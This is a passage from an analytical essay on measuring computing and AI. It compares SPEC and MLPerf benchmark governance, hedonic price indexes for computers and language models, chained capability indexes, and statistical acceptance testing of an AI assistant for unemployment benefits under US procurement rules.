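SPEC has no independent auditors for these suites. It assumes in its rules that testers are honest, and relies largely on competitors to catch mistakes and abuses. The committee behind the suites includes AMD, Arm, IBM, Intel and NVIDIA, and members review results before SPEC publishes them on its website. Companies may publish elsewhere without review, but any SPEC member can then demand the full record of the test, which the company must supply within ten working days.

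SPEC gives the example of a company that claims a score of 1,000. The record shows that the company used 50 chips, and a rival is free to point out publicly that its own machine scores 999 with 25 chips.

This arrangement leaves the checking to people who have the expertise and a motive to find faults. It works less well against a practice that benefits all the large manufacturers, because none of them has much reason to object.

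### What happens when SPEC replaces a suite

SPEC (2026) released its latest suites, CPU 2026, on May 5, 2026. The committee considered more than 70 applications, chose 38, and made 52 benchmarks from them. They include a Python interpreter, a chess engine and a program that translates text with a neural network.

SPEC also set a timetable for retiring the 2017 suites. From August 2026, anyone who submitted a 2017 result to SPEC's website would have to submit a 2026 result too. From November, SPEC would stop accepting 2017 results, and companies that published them elsewhere would have to disclose that the suites had been retired. Because of the overlap, buyers can see scores on both versions for some machines.

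SPEC gives no formula for converting between 2017 and 2026 scores. When it tested real systems on the 2017 suites and on early versions of the new ones, it found that the correlation between the scores was "far from perfect". Even programs that appear in both have new code or new workloads. A machine's 2026 score is normally lower than its 2017 score because the new reference machine is faster.

Scores on a single suite are easier to compare across years, but they don't measure the hardware alone. SPEC intends its scores to depend on the compiler and memory as well as the processor. ServeTheHome's *The Case for Compilers* explains that scores on unchanged hardware typically rise as a suite ages, because compiler developers learn to handle its programs better. So if a 2025 computer beats a 2018 computer's original score by 60%, part of the gain may come from compiler improvements that would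 also raise the old computer's score.

A researcher could separate the two by running the old computer again. Old computers remain available after their makers stop selling them, so researchers could also run a range of them on each new suite and estimate a conversion. In SPEC's example, a full run of one 2026 suite on a server from 2019 takes 5 to 10 hours. The lack of a conversion therefore doesn't prove that the scores can't be linked, though the loose correlation suggests that any conversion would be rough for an individual machine.

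### MLPerf measures the time to reach a quality target

MLPerf applies a similar approach to computers that train and run AI models. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson and colleagues, 2020) sets out the original training tests, and the industry group MLCommons now runs MLPerf. The training tests measure how fast a system can train a model to a target quality, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*.

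The target stops companies from gaining speed by doing the work badly. Suppose system P processes 1,000 training examples a second and needs a million of them to reach the target. System Q uses less precise arithmetic and processes 1,500 a second, but it needs 1.8 million. Q processes examples 50% faster, yet it takes 20 minutes to reach the target, while P takes less than 17. Training times also vary by chance, so testers repeat each run, discard the fastest and slowest times and average the rest.

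MLPerf has two divisions. In the closed division, everyone trains an equivalent model by the same method, so the results compare hardware and the software that drives it. The open division allows other models and methods, so entrants can try new ideas, but their results are harder to compare. ARC Prize made a similar distinction when it reported GPT-6 Astra's scores both with a standard harness and with one that used OpenAI's memory features.

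MLPerf participants review each other's submissions, as SPEC members do. MLPerf's tests of inference (running a finished model) also have audit procedures. One checks whether a system becomes suspiciously fast when given the same input repeatedly, which would suggest it is storing answers instead of computing them.

MLCommons (2026) published the results of training round 6.0, which included two new benchmarks, on June 16, 2026. NVIDIA (2026) reported that in that round, 8,192 of its processors reached the target for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, in about 2 minutes. The much smaller GPT-OSS 20B took more than 7 minutes with 512 processors. The results depend on the number of processors as well as their speed, so the times alone aren't enough to rank the processors.

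Inference results depend just as much on the test conditions. For round 6.0 in April, NVIDIA (2026) listed about 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) a second for the model DeepSeek-R1 in the "offline" test, where all requests are available from the start. It listed about 250,000 in the "interactive" test, which requires quick responses.

MLPerf avoids the hardest problem in AI evaluation by holding the model's quality fixed and measuring time. The quality target is a score on some AI task, but it doesn't have to measure intelligence or any other general ability. It only has to be the same for everyone and hard to reach without doing the computation being timed.

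AI testers could use the same design for some questions about models. They could require a working repair for each of 100 software faults and measure the time or money each model needs. Time and money are familiar units, but a model that never repaired some of the faults would have no finishing time. The tester would also still have to check that the repairs worked, and SWE-bench Verified shows how easily such checks go wrong.

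### Why AI ability is harder to test than speed

In *Human evals are outsourced vibe checks*, Haldar argues that higher processor scores led to measurable gains in real applications, while success for language models is often subjective. His example is summarization, where one customer may want a short summary and another may care only about certain details.

Haldar makes processor scores sound more dependable than SPEC does. SPEC tells buyers that the best test is their own application with their own data, and that no standard benchmark can replace it. But he is right that testing processors is very different from testing language models. SPEC can compare a program's output with the expected output, within a stated tolerance. A program can also check some language model answers, such as arithmetic, but there is no comparable check for the quality of a legal brief.

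SPEC can also give testers the source code and the expected output without ruining the test, because the computer still has to do the calculation. Companies can cheat by skipping some of that work, but SPEC can often change a program to make this harder, as it did by moving input data to disk files. In most AI tests, by contrast, a model that has learned the answers can give them without working them out.

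SPEC's ban on benchmark specials would be hard to copy for a similar reason. An engineer can switch off one compiler optimization and see whether another program slows down. Developers can't remove the effect of 100,000 practice questions from a finished model, so to measure it they would have to train a second model without those questions, which could be very expensive. Giving every model the same practice, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, is a partial substitute.

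Other SPEC rules would transfer more easily. AI companies could publish a compulsory score using common settings alongside any score using their own settings, give competitors the full record of each test on request, and report results only for models that customers can use. These rules don't require an agreed unit of ability, but companies would have to accept that the rules will sometimes make their products look worse. Computer manufacturers had a reason to accept this because customers could not compare their products without a common test.

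### A measurement science or a trade standard?

SPEC meets most of the definition of a stable measurement science when it is judged only on its own programs. Other testers can obtain the same machine and software and repeat a result within a small range. Running time is an amount of a stated property, and results from one suite stay comparable for years if testers account for compiler changes.

Engineers also have a theory that explains the results. Running time equals the number of instructions, times the average number of clock cycles per instruction, times the length of a cycle. If a compiler halves the number of instructions and nothing else changes, the program takes half as long. Engineers can count instructions and cycles separately, so they can find out why one machine is faster than another. AI testers have nothing as precise to explain why one model solves more coding tasks than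 another.

The overall score is more like a trade standard. A committee chooses the programs, gives them equal weight and decides which optimizations are acceptable. Another committee could make different, equally reasonable choices, and some machines would rank differently. No experiment could show that the 1992 suite measured computers' true speed and the 1989 suite did not, because a computer's speed depends on the program it runs.

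SPEC is therefore a good precedent for governing manipulation in AI evaluation, but a weak one for measuring general ability. Its members made manufacturers' tuning to the tests visible, limited its effect on the score and replaced programs that no longer worked as tests, though they never stopped the tuning itself. Although they were measuring speed, which already had a unit, they did not produce an overall score that keeps its meaning from one suite to the next.

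## Quality-adjusted computer prices: comparing products that keep improving

SPEC can retire a benchmark suite and start again, but government statisticians have to publish a price series for computers that continues for decades. Suppose last year's $1,000 computer is no longer sold, and this year's also costs $1,000 but runs twice as fast. If the statisticians record no change in price, they ignore the extra speed. They want a quality-adjusted price index, which is a price series with the effect of product improvement removed.

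### Matching models and chaining the results

The simplest method is to compare the price of each model only with its own price a month earlier. Suppose a shop sells two computers:

| Month | Model A | Model B (twice as fast) |
|---|---|---|
| January | $1,000 | Not yet on sale |
| February | $980 | $1,000 |
| March | Withdrawn | $970 |

Model A's price falls by 2% between January and February, and model B's falls by 3% between February and March. Multiplying the two changes (0.98 × 0.97) gives a March index of about 95, with January at 100. Statisticians call this chaining. No computer is on sale in both January and March, but the two months can be compared because both models are on sale in February.

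The matched-model method assumes that prices in the overlap month reflect the difference in quality. But in February, B was twice as fast as A and cost $20 more. If the shop had cut A's price sharply to compete with B, the index would have recorded the cut. Because the shop kept A at $980 until the model was gone, the index missed nearly all of the improvement.

The method therefore works better in some markets than in others. Berndt, Griliches and Rappaport's *Econometric Estimates of Price Indexes for Personal Computers in the 1990s* found that the average price of personal computers fell by about 11% a year between 1989 and 1992, while a matched-model index fell much faster. Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) cites research showing that the official matched-model index for microprocessors later understated the fall in their prices, once manufacturers stopped cutting the list prices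 of existing chips.

### Estimating the price of speed

Hedonic regression deals with quality directly, by estimating how much more buyers pay for each characteristic. With speed as the only characteristic, the equation is

ln *P* = *a* + *b* ln(speed) + time effect

Here *P* is the price, ln is the natural logarithm and *a* is a constant. *b* measures how steeply price rises with speed, and the time effect is the change in price that remains after allowing for speed. The statistician collects the prices and speeds of many computers over at least two periods, then finds the values of *a*, *b* and the time effect that best fit the data.

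If *b* is 0.8, a computer twice as fast as another costs 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as much in the same year. Last year, a computer with this year's speed would have cost about $1,740. It now costs $1,000, so the quality-adjusted price has fallen to 0.57 of its former value. The result depends heavily on *b*. If *b* were 0.4, the quality-adjusted price of the same computers would have fallen only to 0.76.

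The equation works even if no model is on sale in both years, but the same characteristics must matter in both. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) discusses this difficulty in *Quality-Adjusting Computer Prices in the Producer Price Index*. Putting many years into one regression gives the largest sample, but old and new computers may have little in common. Statisticians can instead run a separate regression for each pair of neighboring periods and chain the resulting short comparisons together.

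### How the method reached official statistics

A. T. Court used hedonic regression for cars in 1939, in a volume published by General Motors. Zvi Griliches revived it for cars in 1961. Gregory Chow applied it to computers in 1967, in what Berndt and Griliches call the classic study.

Official statisticians took much longer. For more than two decades, the US national accounts assumed that computer prices never changed. Suppose the country spent $10 billion on computers in each of two years, while the quality-adjusted price fell by 43%. The accounts would show no growth in the quantity of computing, although it had grown by about 75%. In December 1985 the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the accounts, introduced a computer price index going back to 1969. It relied on hedonic indexes for processors and peripherals that Rosanne Cole of IBM and her colleagues published in 1986.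 The BLS began a pilot study in 1987 and was publishing experimental computer indexes by 1990 (Sinclair and Catron, 1990, *An experimental price index for the computer industry*).

With the new index, the growth rate also depended heavily on the choice of base year, because the accounts valued every year's output at that one year's prices. Suppose an economy produces $90 of ordinary goods and $10 of computing. Ten years later it produces 10% more ordinary goods at the same price, and ten times as much computing at a tenth of the price. Output has grown by 99% at the first year's prices, but by only 20% at the last year's.

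A chained measure calculates each year's growth using up-to-date prices and then multiplies the annual figures together. If the changes in the example were steady, it would show growth of about 36%. The BEA made chained measures its main ones in 1996. The same revision of the accounts introduced quality-adjusted prices for semiconductor imports and exports. Grimm's *Price Indexes for Selected Semiconductors* describes these prices.

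### Whether the coefficient measures value to the user

The economist Sherwin Rosen argued in 1974 that a hedonic equation describes the prices at which many different buyers and sellers trade. The coefficient *b* therefore reflects production costs as well as what buyers want, and it should not be read as the value that buyers place on speed. Buyers who face the same prices can value speed differently. When computers double in speed, a person who only writes letters gains very little, while a weather forecaster may gain a lot.

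Some statisticians preferred to adjust for cost alone. Sinclair and Catron describe the BLS pilot as an attempt to measure the cost of improvements and exclude it from prices. If engineers doubled a computer's speed at no extra cost, this approach would leave the price at $1,000, while the hedonic method would put it at $574. The figures differ because the first method adjusts for what the manufacturer spent and the second for what the market charges for speed, so neither is a mistake.

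Market prices also reflect factors unrelated to performance. The BLS equation in *Quality-Adjusting Computer Prices in the Producer Price Index* includes terms for particular companies, which may capture name recognition, buyer loyalty and warranties. Berndt and Griliches warn that when a market is out of equilibrium, an index covering only some of the models on sale may differ from one covering them all.

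A hedonic index is still useful despite these objections, though they limit what it can show. According to Zhu, Ariel Pakes showed in 2003 that the index gives an upper limit on the change in buyers' cost of living, but doesn't measure the change itself. A statistician can also make a weaker claim, about only what this year's computer would have sold for last year.

### Putting a price on AI capability

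Companies usually charge for language models by the token, and researchers have tried several ways to hold quality constant as token prices change. Epoch AI tracks the price of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed benchmark score. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 33% on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond and cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, Phi 4 scored 53% and cost $0.12 per million. The price fell about 27-fold per year between those two dates, and Epoch AI's fitted trend is a 40-fold fall per year.

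Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a given score fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score and which of six benchmarks was used. The highest estimates should be read cautiously. For GPT-4o's score on GPQA-Diamond, the trend rests on four models released within seven months. The lowest price fell about 60-fold in that time, which becomes a much larger number when converted to an annual rate. Epoch AI also notes that the fastest falls are recent and may not continue.

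In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) priced whole benchmark runs instead of tokens. They multiplied archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's tests. Their equation has the same form as the one for computers, with a benchmark score in place of speed and a steady trend in place of separate time effects. They concentrated on models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. For these, the price of a given score fell about 5-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond and 12-fold on OTIS Mock AIME. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified was also about 5-fold, but it came from 13 data points and its 90% interval ran from a 32-fold fall to a rise in price.

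Prices of open-weight models fell about 5-fold a year on the math test, more slowly than prices overall. Many companies can host these models, which leaves less room for high profit margins. Gundlach and colleagues infer that competition caused part of the faster overall fall and that better hardware and software caused the rest.

Zhu's study is the closest to an official price index. It combines 21,024 list prices with a capability scale that, like the Epoch index, comes from many benchmarks (4,605 scores). From January 2025 to July 2026, a matched-model index fell by 7% a year, and the main hedonic index fell by 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. The average list price rose slightly, so the whole quality-adjusted decline came from the greater capability of the models on sale.

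The decline also came in jumps. Half of it occurred in February and September 2025, when new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. Companies rarely changed the prices of models already on sale, so the matched-model index missed most of the improvement, as it did for model B in the shop. The hedonic index did not fall between January and July 2026.

| Estimate | What it prices | Number by which the price is divided each year |
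|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Tokens from the cheapest model that reaches a set score | 9 to 900 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run at a given score, for the best-value models | About 5 to 12 |
| Zhu, matched models | Tokens from the same model | 1.07 |
| Zhu, hedonic | Tokens at a given capability, across all models studied | 1.7 |

The studies cover different periods and address different questions. A customer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model benefits from price drops that are largely missing from an average over all models. Zhu's indexes also weight rarely used models the same as popular ones. For 56 models with usage data in 2025, the hedonic price fell about 7-fold a year without weights and 22-fold when Zhu weighted models by use. The sample was small and came from one marketplace, but it shows how much the choice of models and weights can affect the measured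 decline.

This choice may soon affect official figures. Zhu notes that the BLS still uses the matched-model method for software in the consumer price index, and that other economists have proposed adjusting software prices with benchmark scores.

### Why tokens can get cheaper while tasks get dearer

A customer pays for tokens but usually wants a finished task. *Token Arena* (2026) gives a formula that connects the two:

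cost per correct answer = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ accuracy

Suppose an old model costs $10 per million tokens, uses 1,000 tokens per question and answers half the questions correctly. Each correct answer costs 2 cents. A new model costs $5 per million tokens and answers 80% correctly, but it reasons at length and uses 8,000 tokens per question. Each correct answer now costs 5 cents, although the price per token has halved. This calculation leaves out the cost of finding and correcting wrong answers, which could make the more accurate model the better choice.

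Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, even as any fixed score became much cheaper to reach. Among the best-value models, scores on GPQA-Diamond improved only about half as fast when the researchers held the cost of the run constant. So record scores rose partly because developers were spending more on each answer.

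The evidence on the cost of completed tasks is mixed. Epoch AI announced in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. According to Zhu, that estimate follows the cheapest way to reach each level of performance, across different models and amounts of reasoning. Zhu could not tell from data on completed tasks whether their cost was falling or rising, and withdrew a result from an earlier version of the paper. Zhu's findings don't contradict Epoch AI's estimate, because Zhu had data on only 14 of the 87 models along Epoch AI's lowest-cost path.

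The main weakness in Zhu's task prices was missing records. The token counts per task came from a single set of measurements in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to every earlier month. Someone could have counted the tokens monthly at the time, but nobody can do that now for models that companies have withdrawn.

### When the quality measure is itself a test score

Computer prices are a good reply to the strong form of the turnover argument. Computers changed constantly and old models left the market, but statisticians built a long price series without needing any one model to stay on sale throughout. They used the short periods when old and new models were sold together, along with the computers' measured characteristics.

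However, the characteristics of computers were easier to measure than AI capability. A statistician can read a computer's memory size from its specification and time its speed with a clock. Manufacturers did tune their machines for speed tests, but this tuning couldn't add memory. For a language model, the characteristic in the equation is a benchmark score or a combination of scores, so errors from contamination and faulty questions can enter the price index.

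Zhu tested how much this matters. Ten benchmarks link older models to newer ones on the capability scale. Six of them seemed to work differently for models released in different years, which could be due to contamination, though models from different years also differ in other ways. Zhu removed the six and recalculated the index, using three statistical methods for handling the uncertainty in each model's capability:

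| Method | Annual price fall with all ten benchmarks | Without the suspect six |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from each model's plausible range (the main method) | 40% | 29% |
| Estimates adjusted toward the average for similar models | 53% | 30% |
| Best estimates treated as exact | 59% | 32% |

The ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two versions. But the spacing between models changed, and the estimated price of extra capability, which corresponds to *b*, fell by about half in the last row of the table. As in the ImageNet replication, the order stayed nearly the same while the levels changed. This matters for a price index because it depends on the distances between models as well as their order.

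Under the same method, the price of extra capability fell by about half over the period, even with all ten benchmarks. Zhu allowed for this by running the regression on 13 months at a time and chaining the results. But nobody can use market prices as a fixed unit of capability, because the premium that buyers pay for a more capable model changes too.

### Chaining across replaced benchmarks

In *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)*, Barr (2026) proposes a chained index of AI capability, calculated as a weighted average of the best published scores on seven benchmarks. When the top five models average more than 90% on a benchmark, he would replace it at the next annual revision. He would calculate the index with both the old and new sets of benchmarks for 90 days and join the two series, as statisticians do with consumer prices.

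The overlap removes the sudden drop in scores when a harder test arrives, but it doesn't make later growth comparable with earlier growth. Suppose the best score on an index's only benchmark rises from 80% to 90%, which raises the index from 100 to 112.5. A harder benchmark then replaces it, and the best score on the new one is 10%. If that score later rises to 20%, chaining by growth rates doubles the index to 225. Had the new benchmark started at 50%, the same 10-point gain would have raised the index only to 135. Price chains avoid this because halving the price of a given computer means the same thing whether it is cheap or expensive.

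Barr's replacements may also change what the series measures. He names FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-2 as successors to SWE-bench Verified, so a series that partly measured software repair would continue with mathematics and abstract puzzles. Overlap between the old and new benchmarks can link their scores numerically, but the linked scores no longer measure one property. The 90% rule also might never have triggered a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, because faulty tasks might have kept scores below 90% indefinitely. The best score was 80.9% when OpenAI abandoned the benchmark.

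A better chain would use estimated difficulties, as the Epoch index does, and keep each link within one skill, but it would still accumulate errors. If each link has an independent random error of about 5%, ten links have a combined error of about 16%. If every link overstates progress by 5%, which could happen when developers prepare for each new test in turn, ten links overstate it by 63%. Replacing tests more often increases the accumulated error because it adds links.

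One bad link can distort the estimated trend. The first version of Zhu's paper included August 2026, the only month whose prices came from live web pages instead of archived ones. The index dropped that month, although the median price change among models priced in both July and August was zero. Including August raises the estimated annual fall from 40% to 52%, so Zhu ended the revised series in July.

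If AI testers have kept a model from the start of a chain, they can check the chain by running that model on the latest benchmark alongside new models, which price statisticians usually can't do with old products. If this direct comparison disagrees with the chained one by more than chance would explain, at least one link is wrong.

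## Acceptance testing: checking a stated requirement instead of measuring ability

Chained indexes compare AI systems across years, but many buyers only need to know whether one product is good enough for a particular job. A benefits office, for example, might want an AI assistant that makes few enough mistakes when answering claimants' questions. It can check a product with an acceptance test, which shows whether a system meets a requirement stated in advance. The most modest proposal for AI evaluation is to run only acceptance tests and give up on a general science of AI ability.

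### Recht's argument about leaderboards

Ben Recht, who led the ImageNet replication, makes part of the case for acceptance testing in *Benchmarking Culture*, his March 2026 summary of a conference talk. He and Deb Raji adapted a definition from Peter Rossi's work on social programs: evaluation is "measuring the difference between articulated expectations of a system and its actual performance." Under this definition, evaluators need an expectation before they can measure anything. In older machine-learning research, the expectation was that a program would predict the labels in a shared dataset. It is much harder to say what people expect of a general-purpose chatbot. Recht describes how OpenAI moved from fairly standard evaluations of GPT-2 to advertising GPT-4's results on standardized exams.

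Recht doesn't propose acceptance testing, and he also distrusts stated expectations. He argues that evaluators express their expectations as numbers to be fair to everyone with a stake in the result, and average over many cases to cover different situations. Once they announce the metric, people optimize for it. He therefore thinks buyers' spending, not leaderboards, will determine what generative AI is worth.

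He is probably right that a leaderboard can't determine what a product is worth, because that depends on the buyer's task and on what else the money could buy. It can still help a buyer decide which products to try. But buyers can also misjudge a product they have used. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a randomized trial of a generative AI tool that helped Colorado officials gather facts for benefits cases. The officials liked the tool, and results were better than in the past, but comparison with a control group did not show the time savings the researchers had predicted. An agency that relied on its staff's opinions might have bought the tool to save time.

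### A test for a benefits assistant

Suppose a state labor department wants an assistant to answer written questions about unemployment benefits. Before it tests a product, it makes these decisions:

| Part of the test | The department's decision |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Fewer than 1% of answers contain a serious error, meaning one that could cost a claimant money or cause a missed deadline |
| Operating conditions | A dated version of the model, with the same prompts, documents and settings that the public will use |
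| Sample | 300 questions drawn at random from those that claimants sent last quarter, none of which the vendor has seen |
| Pass rule | Two caseworkers check every answer against the benefits rules, and the assistant passes if they find no serious error |
| Action on failure | The assistant stays offline; the vendor may fix it and try again with 300 new questions |
| Retest | The department draws a new sample whenever the vendor changes the system or the benefits rules change |

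The department has to settle all of this before it sees any results. Otherwise, if the assistant made six serious errors, officials keen to launch it could decide afterwards that 2% was acceptable.

### What 300 clean answers prove

If each answer has the same probability *p* of a serious error, and errors are independent, the chance of no errors in *n* answers is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), start from the same formula. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible after a clean test, we set this chance to 5%:

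(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 answers without a serious error, the department can say with 95% confidence that the rate of serious errors is below about 1%, because an assistant with a true rate of 1% would pass the test only about one time in 20.

The pass rule is hard on good products, though. An assistant that makes a serious error in only 0.2% of its answers meets the requirement easily but would fail this test 45% of the time. Butler and Finelli call the chance of rejecting a good system the producer's risk, and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. The department can reduce the producer's risk by asking more questions and allowing a few errors:

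| Pass rule | Chance that an assistant with a 1% error rate passes | Chance that an assistant with a 0.2% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| No errors in 300 answers | 5% | 55% |
| At most 2 errors in 630 | 5% | 87% |
| At most 5 errors in 1,050 | 5% | 98% |

### Failures too rare to test for

To show that serious errors occur less than once in 100,000 answers, the department would have to check 300,000 answers and find no serious errors. At two minutes an answer, this would take one caseworker 10,000 hours, or at least five years of full-time work.

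Butler and Finelli considered much stricter requirements. A typical one for aircraft software allows a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, which means an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure. Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must choose between two unappealing options, accepting a weaker requirement or giving up on proving reliability by experiment.

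Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They consider an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a one-in-ten chance of lasting another 9,000. Other evidence, such as the developer's record, can justify more confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini find that it usually adds far too little to support the strictest requirements.

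A buyer might try to avoid this testing by having a second model check the first. If each model is wrong once in 1,000 answers and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only once in a million. But if they make all the same errors, the second model will catch nothing. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson that used 27 versions of one program and a million test inputs. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others for every version. The same may well be true of language models, since the leading coding agents mostly fail the same tasks.

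Running a huge number of trials has become much cheaper since 1993. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the main doubt may then be whether testers can trust the test software and the method for deciding which answers are correct. The department could have one model write 300,000 questions and another grade the answers. If the grader misapplied a benefits rule in the same way as the assistant, it would accept all the resulting wrong answers, however many questions the department used. If it also wrongly flagged one correct answer in 1,000, caseworkers would have about 300 false alarms to check.

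Littlewood and Strigini say the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and the available evidence, and that it changes as technology improves. They complain that people often credit them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Reliability can also become clear after release, when many copies have been in use for years. An AI assistant could build up a record of reliability this way if someone kept checking its answers, but the record would apply only to versions that had been in use.

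### Which obstacles remain

An acceptance test avoids several of the obstacles to a general science of AI ability. The department doesn't need a reference population, because the assistant passes or fails by its own errors. The department also makes no claim about general ability, and it can decide whether to use this year's product without putting last year's on the same scale. The objection that AI systems are unlike people matters much less here, because caseworkers check the answers and don't use them to infer a human trait.

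Updates are still a problem. A pass applies only to the version that the department tested, so a silent update can make the result worthless without anyone noticing. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even an attempted fix may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit on the harm it could do. A vendor's good record is a poor substitute for a retest. Under their simplest assumptions, someone who has seen *n* successes in *n* attempts, and knows nothing else, should expect the next to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If a vendor's last eight updates all passed, the next one still has a 10% chance of failing.

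The sample can also stop representing the questions people ask. Suppose the assistant makes serious errors in 0.2% of its answers to routine questions and 6% of its answers about appeals. If appeals make up 10% of the questions, the overall error rate is 0.78%, which meets the requirement. If mass layoffs lead to more disputed claims and appeals rise to 30% of the questions, the error rate becomes 1.94%, although the assistant hasn't changed. Littlewood and Strigini warned that software's reliability holds only for a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to predict it for another.

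Acceptance tests are still subject to optimization pressure. A vendor who learns the test questions can prepare the assistant for them. Even if the questions change each time, a vendor can keep resubmitting a bad product until it passes by chance. An assistant with a 1% error rate has about a 40% chance of passing the 300-question test at least once in ten attempts. The department could limit the number of attempts or require a larger sample after each failure.

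Buyers can also make a test easier by lowering the requirement. Ho, Martin and Tagal describe how US agencies learned to choose goals they could reliably meet under a 1993 law that requires them to set goals and report results. For 2023, the Social Security Administration aimed to process initial disability claims in an average of 164 days. The actual average was 218 days, and the agency set its 2025 goal at 215. The Department of Homeland Security reported beating its target on every performance measure for a system that picks out travelers and cargo as potential threats. The measures included how often the system was running and how many shipments officers examined, but none covered its accuracy or false alarms.

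Staff time is another limitation, because the department has to test each product separately. Weidinger and colleagues object that case-by-case evaluation rarely scales. If the department retested ten assistants every month, and two caseworkers each spent two minutes on each of 300 answers per test, the work would take 2,400 hours a year, which is more than one full-time job. Agencies that used the same product for the same purpose could share some of this work, but each would still need to check how the product handled local rules.

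### Whether anyone can write the requirement

Companies sell general-purpose models for uses that nobody has listed, so critics can object that no requirement for such a system is complete. The department can partly answer this by limiting the assistant to questions about unemployment benefits. It could program the assistant to send all other questions to a person, then test whether it does so. It might still forget to test something important, such as whether the assistant reveals one claimant's details to another. Ordinary software has this problem too, and Littlewood and Strigini list omissions from the specification among its typical errors.

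The objection is stronger for AI agents, which choose their own steps and may use many tools. Ho, Martin and Tagal reply that evaluators can check whether the whole workflow stays within stated limits on accuracy, safety, recovery from mistakes and handing cases to people. This is good advice for a system with a defined job, but it doesn't help with harms that nobody thought to include, which matter most when a company is about to release a model for general use. A regulator could test such a model for several known dangers, but passing every test would not show that the model was safe in general.

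Critics can also object that choosing a threshold, such as 1% rather than 0.1% or 5%, already requires valid measurement. One way to choose is to work back from the consequences. Littlewood and Strigini explain that under the aviation limit of one failure in a billion hours, a critical system has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. If the labor department receives 100,000 questions a year, a 1% rate of serious errors means 1,000 serious errors a year.

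The department could also compare the assistant with its own staff. If caseworkers made serious errors in 2% of their answers to the same kinds of question, an assistant with a 1% error rate would be an improvement. The department would have to sample and check the caseworkers' answers to find their rate. So the critics are right that the department needs valid measurement, but counting errors of a defined kind is much easier than measuring general ability.

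The department must also choose whether to limit serious errors per answer or per claimant. If 1% of answers contain a serious error and errors are independent, a claimant who asks 20 questions has an 18% chance of receiving at least one, so a limit per claimant might protect people better. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar point about flight-control software. It is most likely to fail dangerously at takeoff and landing, so a limit per flight may make more sense than a limit per hour.

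The department can use measurement to estimate how many errors to expect, but not to decide how many are acceptable. Littlewood and Strigini regard accepting a weaker safety requirement as a social and political decision.

### What US government buyers require

Buyers can't run an acceptance test if their contract forbids it. Ho, Martin and Tagal begin with a prominent law school that nearly licensed a generative AI product under terms that barred it from conducting any "test or review". The school got the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations.

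US federal agencies have more protection. Under long-standing purchasing rules, the government can inspect and test what it buys, ask for a trial of the first item before it commits to a full order, and set performance standards for services. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) added rules specific to AI. One memo, on the government's use of AI, requires agencies to test systems it classes as high-impact in realistic conditions before deployment, and to stop using any that don't comply, according to Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction*.

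The other memo, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), covers purchases. According to the OECD, it applies to contracts from solicitations issued since September 30, 2025. Ho, Martin and Tagal say it calls for plans with measurable outcomes, which officials use to monitor the vendor's performance. Contracts must allow regular independent evaluation and must not prevent an agency from sharing a vendor's test results internally.

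These rules cover most parts of an acceptance test, but agencies still have to write the requirements and do the testing. Ho, Martin and Tagal found little sign of either in the evaluation plans that agencies publish under a separate 2018 law. In 2024, Homeland Security reported 26 AI uses that could affect people's rights, but its 2025 plan mentioned none of them. The Treasury has more than 100,000 employees but fewer than five full-time staff dedicated to evaluation. The OMB rules are also easier to undo than a law, because a new administration can rescind them.

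The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, issued a contract clause for language models on September 28, 2026. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that it took effect on October 19. The clause addresses two problems that acceptance tests leave open. Contractors must notify the government of changes to a model. The Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that this also applies when they build on another company's model and depend on that company for the information. The government may also run automated tests of a model's truthfulness, bias and safety, and may suspend its use at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. An earlier draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem.

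The clause is much less specific about what counts as good enough. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements*, contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to prioritize accuracy and objectivity. That wording gives no error rate to test against, so an agency wanting a 1% limit on serious errors would have to write the limit, the sample and the pass rule into its own contract.
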